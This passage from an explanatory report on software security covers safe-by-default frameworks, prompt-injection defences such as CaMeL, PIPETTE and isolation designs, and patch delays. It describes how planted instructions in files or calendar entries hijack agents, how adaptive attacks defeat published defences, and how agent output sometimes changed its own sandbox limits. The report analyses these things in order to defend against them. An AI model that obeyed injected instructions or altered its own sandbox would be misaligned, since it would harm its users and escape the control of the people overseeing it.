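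These frameworks include about twenty protections that the security team maintains and that work without any action from application developers. Several of them overlap. To plant a script in a server-generated page, an attacker would have to get past the type check, find a flaw in the template system, and defeat a browser rule that allows only scripts carrying a one-time code.

The counts depend on outsiders reporting flaws. But Google pays for these reports, and their number fell while both the payments and the number of applications rose, so a lack of interest from researchers is unlikely to explain the decline.

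Wang and colleagues give another reason to credit the compiler check. From 2018 onwards, browser-side cross-site scripting made up a falling share of the serious flaws that outsiders reported. A growing proportion of the remaining cross-site scripting flaws came from old, exempt code that did not use the safe functions, even though the amount of exempt code was shrinking. A general improvement in security, such as better protection in browsers, would probably have reduced flaws in old and new code alike. The study had no controlled comparison, so this evidence is only suggestive.

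Part of the system has since moved into browsers as a web standard called Trusted Types. With it turned on, the browser rejects plain text wherever a page could run it as code, and accepts only values of approved types. Other companies can therefore use the idea without Google's compiler. Each site still has to turn the feature on and change any code that breaks, so Trusted Types is not yet the default for the web as a whole.

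### What made the declines possible

Google had unusual control over the code that had to change. Its developers keep most of their code in one repository, use the same build tools, and cannot add code that fails to compile. Wang and colleagues say these conditions, along with mandatory code review and named owners for each file, make their method easy to adopt. A single open-source project can use the method's tools without these conditions, and Google has released versions for outsiders. But a small business that runs an old website with twenty add-ons by different authors has no compiler that all of that code must pass through.

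Google reduced cross-site scripting by making a safe design compulsory. Its engineers also described the method and published the code, but this did not produce the same decline elsewhere. Years later, cross-site scripting still ranked first on MITRE's 2025 list.

Developers also had to find the safe way tolerable. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes in Android needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Google rolled back medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Many of the same engineers wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, but teams may have chosen Rust for components that were easier to build. Rust also saved memory in places. Google could run its new software for ultra-wideband, a short-range radio technology, inside an existing process, which avoided the several megabytes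 a separate sandbox would have needed.

These data come from Google, which has invested heavily in both programmes and benefits if they look successful. Outsiders can count the Android flaws themselves because the bulletins are public, and research at the Technical University of Darmstadt supports the finding that flaws become rarer as code ages. The web figures rely much more on Google's own reporting. The declines are so large that selective counting is unlikely to explain them, but the exact numbers are less certain than the direction.

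Neither vulnerability class has disappeared, even at Google. Memory flaws could still have made up almost a fifth of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025, and Vander Stoep expects C and C++ to persist. Google came much closer to eliminating the other class from its web applications, probably because replacing a web page's unsafe functions is easier than replacing an operating system's language.

Both programmes also started with a complete fix. Rust existed before Android's developers adopted it, and engineers knew how to escape text correctly before Google built the escaping into its templates. In each case a compiler could check the code by a fixed rule, such as whether a value has the type `SafeHtml`, without judging whether the text was malicious. Google then got tens of thousands of developers to use these fixes without having to think about them. For a vulnerability class with no complete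 fix, someone would have to invent one before this approach could work.

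## Whether prompt injection has a fix

Researchers are looking for a fix for prompt injection in two places. One is the language model, which would have to ignore instructions planted in the text it reads. The other is the ordinary software around the model, which could stop a successful injection from doing damage.

### The case that models have no boundary to enforce

David C of the NCSC makes the best-known argument against a fix inside the model. Parameterised queries work because a database already treats commands and values differently.

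A language model does not distinguish instructions from data. It takes all the text so far, divided into tokens (words or pieces of words), and predicts the most likely next token. The developer's instructions, the user's question and a stranger's email all enter this calculation in the same way. Developers can train a model to put instructions ahead of data, mark the data with tags, or scan it for attacks. David C thinks each of these methods imposes the distinction on a technology that lacks it. He thinks it "very possible" that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

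Tests of tagging support him. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well "spotlighting", a way of marking outside text so that the model can recognise it, protected Qwen3-4B, a small model. Against plain orders to ignore the user, spotlighting cut the attackers' success rate from 25.2% to 17.4%. Against text that imitated the formatting that separates messages, it made almost no difference (46.2% without it, 45.7% with it). That formatting also consists of tokens, so an attacker can copy it.

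David C would rather think of the model as a "confused deputy", a program that someone with fewer powers tricks into misusing its own. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by making it check whose request it is serving. He calls language models "inherently confusable", so he advises developers to reduce both the chance of a successful attack and the harm it can do. If a model reads strangers' emails and can also use tools, he says the developer should assume that a stranger controls those tools directly. He recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that reads email from anyone on the internet would then have only the tools its developer would give to anyone. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that a language model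 may be the wrong choice.

This argument shows that current models cannot guarantee safety, but it doesn't show how often they will fail. Models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them, such as which language a sentence is in, and a model might learn to separate instructions from data so well that attacks rarely work. Whether a low success rate is safe enough depends on how many times an attacker can try.

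### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, assume that the model will stay vulnerable and ask which agents can be safe anyway. An agent here is a language model that can use tools, such as an email account. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

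| Design | Restriction | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Very little, because outside data never reaches the model |
| Plan-then-execute | The model lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and can return only a limited answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misjudged |
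| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text and has no tools | Change a value that the first model passes on unseen |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads any outside data | Change the data the program handles |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | Influence the step before the deletion |

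Suppose an employee asks an assistant to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model reads all the files and also sends the email, a malicious file can contain instructions for it to collect other documents and send them to the attacker. With map-reduce, the software gives each file to a separate model that can answer only whether the file is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done the same with a fake invoice.

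The best-known working system of this kind is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025. It extends the dual LLM design by having the planning model write a program. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to his boss, John Doe. The planning model receives only this request and writes something like the program in the first column.

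| Program | What happens | What a malicious calendar entry can do |
|---|---|---|
| `a = read_calendar(today)` | Ordinary software fetches the entries and stores them under the name `a` | Nothing yet, because no model has read it |
| `b = reader("tidy this up", a)` | A second model, which has no tools, rewrites the entries | Make the second model write something false |
| `send_email(b, "john.doe@company.com")` | The software inserts the text and sends the email | Nothing more, because the address and the action are already fixed |

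The planning model handles `a` and `b` only by name, and the software fills in their values when it calls each tool. The model therefore can't read any instructions in the calendar entry. If the entry contains an instruction to forward the user's inbox to a stranger, it can at worst put nonsense in the email to John.

The program above is safe partly because the user supplied the address. In other tasks the address has to come from outside text, and an attacker who changes that text could redirect the email without adding a step to the program. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL with designs that also track where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted content cannot reach a consequential action. Such a system might refuse to send a confidential file to an address it found in a stranger's email.

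As with a parameterised query, the command is final before the attacker's text arrives. The resemblance is probably not a coincidence, because Kern, who led Google's work on cross-site scripting, helped design CaMeL. Like the compiler checks behind the declines at Google, the software that runs the program follows fixed rules and never has to detect malicious text.

### What isolation costs and what it leaves exposed

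He et al. independently tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks in which attackers plant text in the data an agent reads. They ran 420 cases for each of five static attacks, which are written in advance and do not adapt to the defence, and 97 tasks without an attack.

| | Qwen3-4B, no defence | Qwen3-4B with CaMeL | Llama-8B, no defence | Llama-8B with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
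| Attacks that succeeded | 33.3% | 1.7% | 13.5% | 1.3% |
| Tasks completed, no attack | 61.9% | 57.7% | 40.2% | 41.2% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 44.5% | 37.1% | 33.1% | 28.0% |

Without an attack, Qwen3-4B completed four fewer of the 97 tasks with CaMeL than without it, and Llama-8B completed one more. The losses under attack were larger. He and colleagues explain that isolation can block legitimate tool calls when their details, or the choice of the next step, depend on what the agent has just read. Both models are small and fail about half the tasks even without a defence, so the table may understate how many tasks CaMeL makes impossible, because these models would probably have failed some of them anyway.

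Isolation does not prevent all harm, since 1–2% of attacks still succeed. Some of these could be injections that change the data in a permitted action, but He and colleagues don't break them down by type.

A more serious limit comes from the requests, which Ma and colleagues sort into three kinds. In a fully specified request, the user gives the action and all its details, such as paying £50 to a named account. In a "param-open" request, the user names the action but leaves the details to a document, such as paying the attached bill. In an "action-open" request, the user tells the agent to do whatever the document asks. Attacks succeeded far more often on action-open requests than on the other two.

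A planning model can write a complete program for the first kind of request, and for the second if a rule checks the details. It can't plan an action-open request in advance, because the user has deliberately let outside text decide what happens. The agent has to follow some instructions from a stranger, and no rule about where a text came from can separate the landlord's genuine request from an attacker's. Ma and colleagues note that people typically use agents for the less precise kinds of request, because they want to delegate the details.

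Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and they intend their designs for agents with narrower jobs. Among the ten such applications they worked through, an email and calendar assistant could use three of the six designs, but a software engineering agent, which has to read unfamiliar code and documentation and then act on it, could use only the dual LLM.

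Developers can also undermine a restriction when they build it. Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, told a conference in London that lists of approved commands had sometimes made attacks easier, because the attacker needed only commands that were already on the list (Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026)). In other cases the agent's output had changed the limits of its own sandbox. He also discussed a simpler safeguard, Meta's "rule of two". Under this rule, an agent needs human approval to have all three of these properties in one session: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. Fogel called the rule helpful but incomplete, and said researchers had already shown attacks that work with only two of the properties.

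### Training models to resist

The strongest reason to keep improving the model is that most people want agents that can handle open-ended requests. A model that reliably ignored injected instructions would protect every application built on it, without a planning step or a list of permitted actions.

Developers train models against attacks that they generate themselves, as OpenAI did for Atlas. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing with other models instead of learning from fixed examples. OpenAI also says there that its latest models have already "saturated" the commonly used robustness tests.

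He and colleagues found that collecting as many successful attacks as possible for such a programme can backfire. They set two published attack tools against Qwen3-4B. One of them, PISmith, broke 68.8% of 560 practice tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks; the other, RL-Hammer, broke 33.4% and produced 4,282. According to Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the model trained on the larger collection then did worse against unfamiliar attacks, which hijacked it in 19 of 40 test cases, compared with 11 for the model trained on the smaller one. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. He and colleagues think the tools had mostly found new wordings of a few tricks, so the extra attacks taught the model little.

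Their own method, PIPETTE, gives the attacking model an extra reward when it succeeds with a technique it has not used before. The defending model then learns to check, before each action, whether the text it has just read contains an instruction and whether every planned tool call serves the user's request.

The training also has to stop the model from simply giving up whenever a document looks suspicious, which would defeat the attack and the user's task together. PIPETTE therefore scores individual tokens as well as the final outcome. For each token the model produces, the software calculates how likely the same model would have been to produce it under two opposite orders:

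score = log (probability if told to ignore the injection / probability if told to obey it)

A token with a probability of 0.6 when the model is told to ignore the injected instructions and 0.2 when it is told to obey them gets a score of log 3, or about 1.1, and training makes that token more likely. A token that fits the attacker's task gets a negative score. The model learns to keep reading the useful part of a contaminated document.

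In tests with the same static attacks He and colleagues used for CaMeL, PIPETTE did better than CaMeL on every measure for Qwen3-4B. Attackers succeeded 0.5% of the time, and the model completed 57.9% of its tasks under attack and 64.9% without one. These figures alone don't show that training is the better approach, because PIPETTE's low attack success rate reflects how the model responded to those particular texts, whereas CaMeL's depends mainly on rules that apply regardless of the text.

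AI labs' own test results have improved quickly. The figures below come from the system cards for Anthropic's Claude models, where the company reports its tests of each new model. They give the chance that an attacker using indirect prompt injection succeeds at least once in a given number of attempts.

| Model | Test | One attempt | More attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, late 2025 | Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63.0% within 100 |
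| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Operating a screen, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

The first row comes from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the next two from VentureBeat, and the last two from Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, which quotes the card. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI models. Its benchmark may have changed between late 2025 and mid-2026, so only the last two rows can be safely compared. The success rate fell by more than half between those models.

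Opus 4.6's resistance to prompt injection depended heavily on the task. It resisted every attack on a coding task but usually failed when it operated a computer through its screen. Even with Anthropic's added safeguards, attackers succeeded within 200 attempts 57.1% of the time. By July, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that no attack had succeeded against the Opus 5 browser agent in 129 test scenarios. That result is impressive, but it is still consistent with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/129).

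Other companies' models did much worse on the Gray Swan benchmark in the Opus 5 card. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, only slightly below the 20.8% for Sol's predecessor. OpenAI's claim about saturated tests dates from the same month, so OpenAI and Anthropic evidently had different tests in mind. Anthropic also had an interest in publishing a comparison that favored its own model.

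Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker appeared later in 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, with Anthropic's models close behind, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan developed some of the tracker's new tests with Nvidia, but Nvidia's model had the worst result, which suggests that the partnership did not soften the findings. The wide gap between models also means that, for now, only a few companies' models are resistant.

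### What repeated attempts do to a low success rate

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports a success rate of 1% against one Anthropic system, from an adaptive attacker who combined several known techniques. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker revises against a particular defence until it works or the attempts run out. The article describes the 1% as a meaningful risk, not a solved problem, and the arithmetic is the same as for a phishing email sent to many employees. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

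1 − (1 − p)^n

| Attempts | Success rate of 1% per attempt | Success rate of 0.2% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.2% |
| 15 | 14% | 3% |
| 100 | 63% | 18% |
| 200 | 87% | 33% |
| 500 | 99% | 63% |

An attacker with a 1% chance per attempt needs 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success. At 0.2%, the rate for Opus 5, the attacker needs about 350. Cutting the success rate to a fifth therefore means about five times as many attempts. That is a real gain if each attempt takes money or effort, but a small one if a script can make them all overnight.

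Real attempts are not independent. At 4.7% per attempt, the formula predicts that attacks on Opus 4.5 will succeed in 38% of cases after 10 attempts and 99% after 100, but the measured rates were 33.6% and 63.0%. A simple explanation is that some situations are much harder to attack than others. If the attacker could never succeed in 37% of the test cases and had a 7.5% chance per attempt in the other 63%, the overall rates would be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after 10 and 63% after 100, almost exactly what Gray Swan found. Other mixtures would also fit, but any of them would imply that retries by the same attacker eventually stop helping. An attacker with better methods could still succeed in the remaining cases.

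Defenders can also limit the number of attempts. David C recommends logging failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably have to refine an attack and the early failures may give it away. Logging works less well when the attacker plants one text where many agents will read it. If 10,000 agents visit a web page with an injection that succeeds 0.2% of the time, it hijacks 20 of them on average, and each agent's owner sees only one attempt.

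### Attackers who adapt to the defence

The low rates in system cards are much less reassuring because earlier low rates did not hold up. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Two mainly concerned jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, and the rest were defences against prompt injection. The researchers, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, used adaptive attacks, in which a program with plenty of computing power proposed an attack, scored the result, and used the score to choose the next attempt. They also ran a competition with over 500 human participants.

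| Defence | How it works | Success rate of static attacks | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on past attacks | 2% | 96% |
| PIGuard | Filters out suspicious text | Not given | 71% |
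| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | Not given | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Three other filters, including one that Google sells, let through more than 90% of adaptive attacks. On a selected subset of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants as a group succeeded every time. Automated tests can therefore miss weaknesses that people find.

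Nasr and colleagues wanted to learn whether the defences could be broken at all, so they did not limit the attacker's resources. Ordinary criminals may be less persistent. Ma and colleagues tested a much more limited attacker, a language model that had only a few attempts and did not know which defence it faced, what the user had asked for, or how the agent worked internally. It wrote each new injection after studying which earlier ones had worked. The PIGuard defence had blocked every static attack on an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, but this attacker got through 28.0% of the time.

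Ma and colleagues tested ten defences. Five kept the success rate of static attacks near zero on GPT-4o-mini, but an adaptive attacker succeeded more often against all of these except Progent, which restricts the tool calls an agent may make. They found that designs of this kind could provide real protection even under adaptive attack. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke was an isolation design, so their results are not evidence against CaMeL. Several of these researchers also worked on CaMeL, and their findings are the best evidence for the approach they prefer. However, the attacks are public, and other groups have since confirmed that fixed tests overstate protection.

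The November 2026 PIPETTE study (He et al.) is a harder test of the claim that training can work. It used 40 AgentDojo cases in which simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B, and gave two automated attackers about 250 attempts at each case. The table shows the stronger attacker's results.

| Model | Before PIPETTE | After PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 17.5% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 5.0% |
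| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | 10.0% |

OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to rank its developer's and user's instructions above other text, but attackers still succeeded in 37 of the 40 cases. PIPETTE cut this to four. With so few cases, the true attack success rate with PIPETTE could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 24%, but the improvement is far too large to be due to chance. The rate on everyday tasks would presumably be lower, because the cases were known weak spots.

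Two things could raise the attack success rate. First, He and colleagues used a small model to write the attacks, and they say that attacks with a larger budget might succeed more often. Their results for MetaSecAlign suggest how much this could matter. Their stronger attacker, a version of the search that Nasr and colleagues had used, broke MetaSecAlign on Llama-8B in 12.5% of cases, compared with 96% in the earlier study. The models and cases differed, and Llama-8B was hard to hijack even without a defence, but an attack that usually fails against a defence known to be weak can't show that a new one is strong. Second, PIPETTE trained against the original model only once, so nobody has yet looked for weaknesses that the training created.

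Research on image recognition also gives reason for caution. Attackers can make a model misidentify a picture by changing it slightly, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that this problem is still open after more than a decade. Nasr and colleagues report that one approach in that field, continually generating new attacks against the model during training, did produce lasting gains. OpenAI's self-play is closer to this approach than training on a fixed collection of attacks is, so it could do better than the 12 defences did, though the gains in image recognition covered only the kinds of attack included in training.

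### What developers could adopt

The laboratories do not claim to have a complete fix. Fox News' *OpenAI admits AI browsers face unsolvable prompt attacks* reports that OpenAI is responding with faster patching, continuous testing and layers of defence, and that Anthropic and Google have also argued for controls in the system's design as well as in the model. When Gray Swan launched its tracker, its chief scientist, Zico Kolter, warned that attackers were already moving to long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions.

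All three companies have an interest in this position, because they would lose sales if they restricted their general-purpose agents to tasks that a program can plan in advance. But their statements agree with the findings of academic researchers with no agent to sell, such as Ma and colleagues.

Isolation comes closest to being a fix for prompt injection, as parameterised queries were for SQL injection. When developers apply it fully, a planted instruction cannot add an action to the agent's plan, however it is worded. But an attacker can still falsify the data the agent handles, and a false invoice can cost as much as a hijacked payment. Microsoft has developed a similar system, FIDES, which uses information flow control (tracking where data came from and restricting where it may go) to block indirect injection by fixed rules.

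A company that wants an agent to sort invoices or answer questions about orders could adopt such a design today and lose little. Attacks on this kind of software could decline if the makers of agent-building tools made isolation the default, as Google did with `SafeHtml`. Developers have no equivalent choice for a browser agent that reads any page and acts on what it finds. Their best options are to use a well-trained model and tightly limit what the agent may do, much as Chromium's developers confined C++ code they expected to contain flaws.

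## How long fixes take to reach running systems

Even if isolation works, it protects only the companies that build it into their agents. Adoption could be slow, as it is with ordinary software, where many organisations take more than a month to install patches even for flaws that criminals are already using. AI tools now find old flaws much faster than people did, but so far this has mostly increased the number of flaws waiting for a patch.

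### Patching flaws that attackers already use

The KEV catalogue is a favourable test of patching, because attackers are known to exploit every flaw in it and CISA adds a flaw only when users can act on it. Yet Verizon found that organisations fully remediated only 26% of KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to full remediation rose from 32 days to 43.

Exploited flaws were also the entry point in 31% of the 19,905 breaches Verizon counted, or about 6,200. The share was 20% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point* (2026). The security company runZero (2026) points out that 69% of breaches began another way, so a company that patched everything would still be exposed to most of them.

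Patching got worse mainly because there was more of it to do. CyberScoop reports that the median organisation, among more than 13,000, had 16 KEV flaws to patch in 2025, up from 11 the year before. Since 38% of 11 and 26% of 16 are both about four, a typical organisation may have fixed as many flaws as before. Multiplying a median by an overall share is crude, but more detailed data show a similar pattern. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes over a billion patching records that Qualys, a security company, supplied to Verizon. In the table, an instance is one occurrence of a KEV flaw in a customer's systems, and the last row is calculated from the two above it.

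| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances of KEV flaws | 295.8 million | 527.3 million |
| Still open 28 days after the KEV listing | 27% | 35% |
| Closed within 28 days | about 216 million | about 343 million |

Organisations closed nearly 60% more instances within four weeks, but the total number of instances grew by 78%. Some of that growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, because the median number of KEV flaws per organisation rose by less than half. About 9% of instances, roughly 47 million, stayed open with no prospect of closure.

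Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detection to closure, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. This is probably because Qualys timed the fix on each computer separately, while Verizon timed how long it took to fix every affected computer. A company with a flaw on 500 computers might patch most of them in nine days but need another month for the few it can't restart or has lost track of, any one of which may be enough for an attacker.

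Verizon's researchers suggest that patching may have reached a "speed of light", a limit on how fast people can test and install updates. According to runZero, Verizon found that even the best organisations fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection. IT Brew's *By the numbers* reports that Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, said at the launch that telling people to patch faster was no longer an argument because "it's impossible". Abbasi concludes that companies need automated patching, which Qualys sells. Four years of data can't show whether the limit is permanent, but they make laziness an unlikely explanation.

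CISA (2026) issued a directive on 10 June that requires US federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and lets them defer others. Agencies have three days to fix the most urgent flaws. CyberScoop (2026) reports that at one large agency, 1% of flaws fell into that group and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Setting priorities this way is sensible, but it allows a vulnerability class to stay widespread while the harm it does falls.

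The older classes are still common among unpatched flaws. Four of the five weaknesses that Verizon found most often in the KEV catalogue are memory errors, including use-after-free and heap overflow.

### Patches that have to pass through other people's code

An organisation can install a patch only once one exists for the product it uses. Much software consists largely of libraries, packages of code that other people wrote, and those libraries use further libraries. Developers who use Java, a common language for business software, usually get libraries through a system called Maven.

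Suppose a payroll program uses a reporting library, which uses a networking library, which uses a logging library with a flaw. The logging library's developers publish a corrected version. But the networking library specifies the exact version to use, so it keeps using the old one until its own developers change that line and publish a new release. The reporting library's developers then have to do the same. If either group has abandoned its project, the payroll developers have to override the version themselves, provided they know their program includes the logging library.

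One such flaw was Log4Shell, disclosed in December 2021, which let attackers run their own code on many servers through the logging library log4j-core. *Mitigating Persistence of Open-Source Vulnerabilities in Maven Ecosystem* (2023) traced how the fix spread, using a map of 541,753 libraries and the 83 million links between their versions. It counted a library as affected if its newest version still depended on a vulnerable version of log4j-core, directly or through other libraries.

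After three months, 65% of the libraries that had used a vulnerable version of log4j-core were still affected. If the share had kept falling at the same proportional rate, it would have reached half after about 145 days (90 × ln 2 / −ln 0.65), but it took 308. Most libraries that used log4j-core directly had updated early, while those that got it through other libraries had to wait. Fifteen months after disclosure, developers were still publishing new releases that contained the flaw, and 94% of these got it through another library. Finished programs were affected too. Of 973 popular GitHub projects that included log4j-core, 392 still had a vulnerable version.

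Log4Shell was among the most publicised flaws, so fixes for others could be expected to spread more slowly. At disclosure, 82.22% of the flaws in the study affected more than half of their downstream libraries. On 1 April 2023, 58.73% still did. Only about 9% no longer affected the newest version of any downstream library.

These figures probably overstate the danger. An abandoned library never gets a newer version, so it permanently counts as affected even if nobody uses it. Many programs also include a flawed library without calling the faulty part. The flaws had been public for anywhere from days to many years, so 58.73% is not the share still affected after any particular period.

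The same caution applies to *The Ripple Effect of Vulnerabilities in Maven Central* (Ul Haq, Wang and Allison, 2025), which examined about four million releases, including old ones. Only 1% had a known flaw of their own, but 46.8% had one through a library they depended on. The most used group of libraries had slightly more flaws than the least used, so choosing a popular library did not protect developers.

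The delay has a partial technical remedy. Maven lets developers accept a range of versions so that fixes arrive automatically, but 99.21% of the version requests in the 2023 study named a single version. Developers do this because they fear that an update will break their program. The researchers built Ranger, a tool that finds compatible newer versions and restores the range. It succeeded for about 76% of the version requests they tried, which repaired about 90% of the vulnerable downstream projects without any work from their developers. Ranger would provide a secure default for updates if it were used throughout Maven, but the researchers had only tested it in an evaluation.

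Writing a fix usually takes less time than getting it onto running systems. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2023) matched CVE records to code changes in about 9,800 projects. The median time to fix a flaw was 34 days, and the median fix took one code change, but a flaw had a 20% chance of still being open after 150 days. The study left out fixes that took more than a year, so the true delays are longer. The median was 27 days for projects in languages that manage memory automatically and 56 days for the others.

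The delays in these studies start from different points, and adding them together would be a mistake.

| What someone measured | Clock starts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A project corrects its own code (Przymus and colleagues) | Publication of the flaw, or the first code change that mentions it | Median 34 days |
| Half of the downstream libraries are free of Log4Shell | Publication of the flaw | 308 days |
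| An organisation fully patches a KEV flaw (Verizon) | Detection in its systems | Median 43 days |
| A Java library removes a flaw (Ul Haq and colleagues) | First release that contained the flaw | Average about 1,700 days |

The 1,700 days include the years before anyone knew about the flaw. That is close to the four-year average lifetime of flaws found in C and C++ projects.

### AI and the backlog of old flaws

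If flaws go unnoticed in code for years, software that finds them quickly could shorten the life of a whole class of vulnerabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws. A month later, these partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws in their software, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws.

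Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, then checked 1,752 of the reports that the model had rated high or critical. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and 62.4% to be high or critical. Anthropic wrote that progress used to depend on how quickly people could find flaws and now depends on how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. Some volunteer maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down.

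Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to open-source projects. Coopersmith (2026) copied the May figures to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November figures.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws disclosed | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
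| Disclosed, not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Although the share of disclosed flaws that had been patched doubled, the backlog of unpatched ones tripled. Over those 164 days, Anthropic disclosed about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. Some of the disclosures were recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, so the true number of patches is higher. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* uses "patched upstream" to mean only that the project itself has a patch. Every program that uses the project then has to adopt that patch, with the delays seen in Maven.

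Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's records about five months into the project. The dashboard listed 421 patched flaws, but the detailed ledger behind it listed only 202. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In 18 cases, somebody had fixed the flaw before Anthropic reported it. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but his figures come from Anthropic's own pages and are easy to check.

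Organisations that control their own code have moved much faster. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser in two weeks. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. With Mythos Preview, it then fixed 271 flaws in a single release, Firefox 150, according to Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026). Anthropic also reports that companies used another of its models to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. Mozilla has paid staff who know the code, and Firefox updates itself on most users' computers. A volunteer who maintains a library has neither advantage, and has also had to deal with plausible but wrong reports from other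 people's AI tools. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* notes that such reports are easy to generate and slow to check.

Finding flaws faster also can't eliminate a class while developers keep adding to it. In the earlier example, the number of hidden memory flaws stayed at 1,000 when developers kept writing unsafe code. If AI raised the share they fixed each year from 22% to 50%, the number would fall to 440 and level off, because they would then fix 220 flaws a year and add 220 new ones. Stopping the unsafe code reduced the number to 83 in ten years with no improvement in finding. Doing both would work best. AI may also write much of the new code, which makes Google's safe defaults more valuable, because a compiler that rejects unsafe code does so whoever wrote it.

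Attackers can use the same tools. Anthropic warns that models like Mythos Preview greatly reduce the time and cost of finding and exploiting flaws, and that it is dangerous when people find flaws quickly but patch them slowly. A published patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to see what was wrong.

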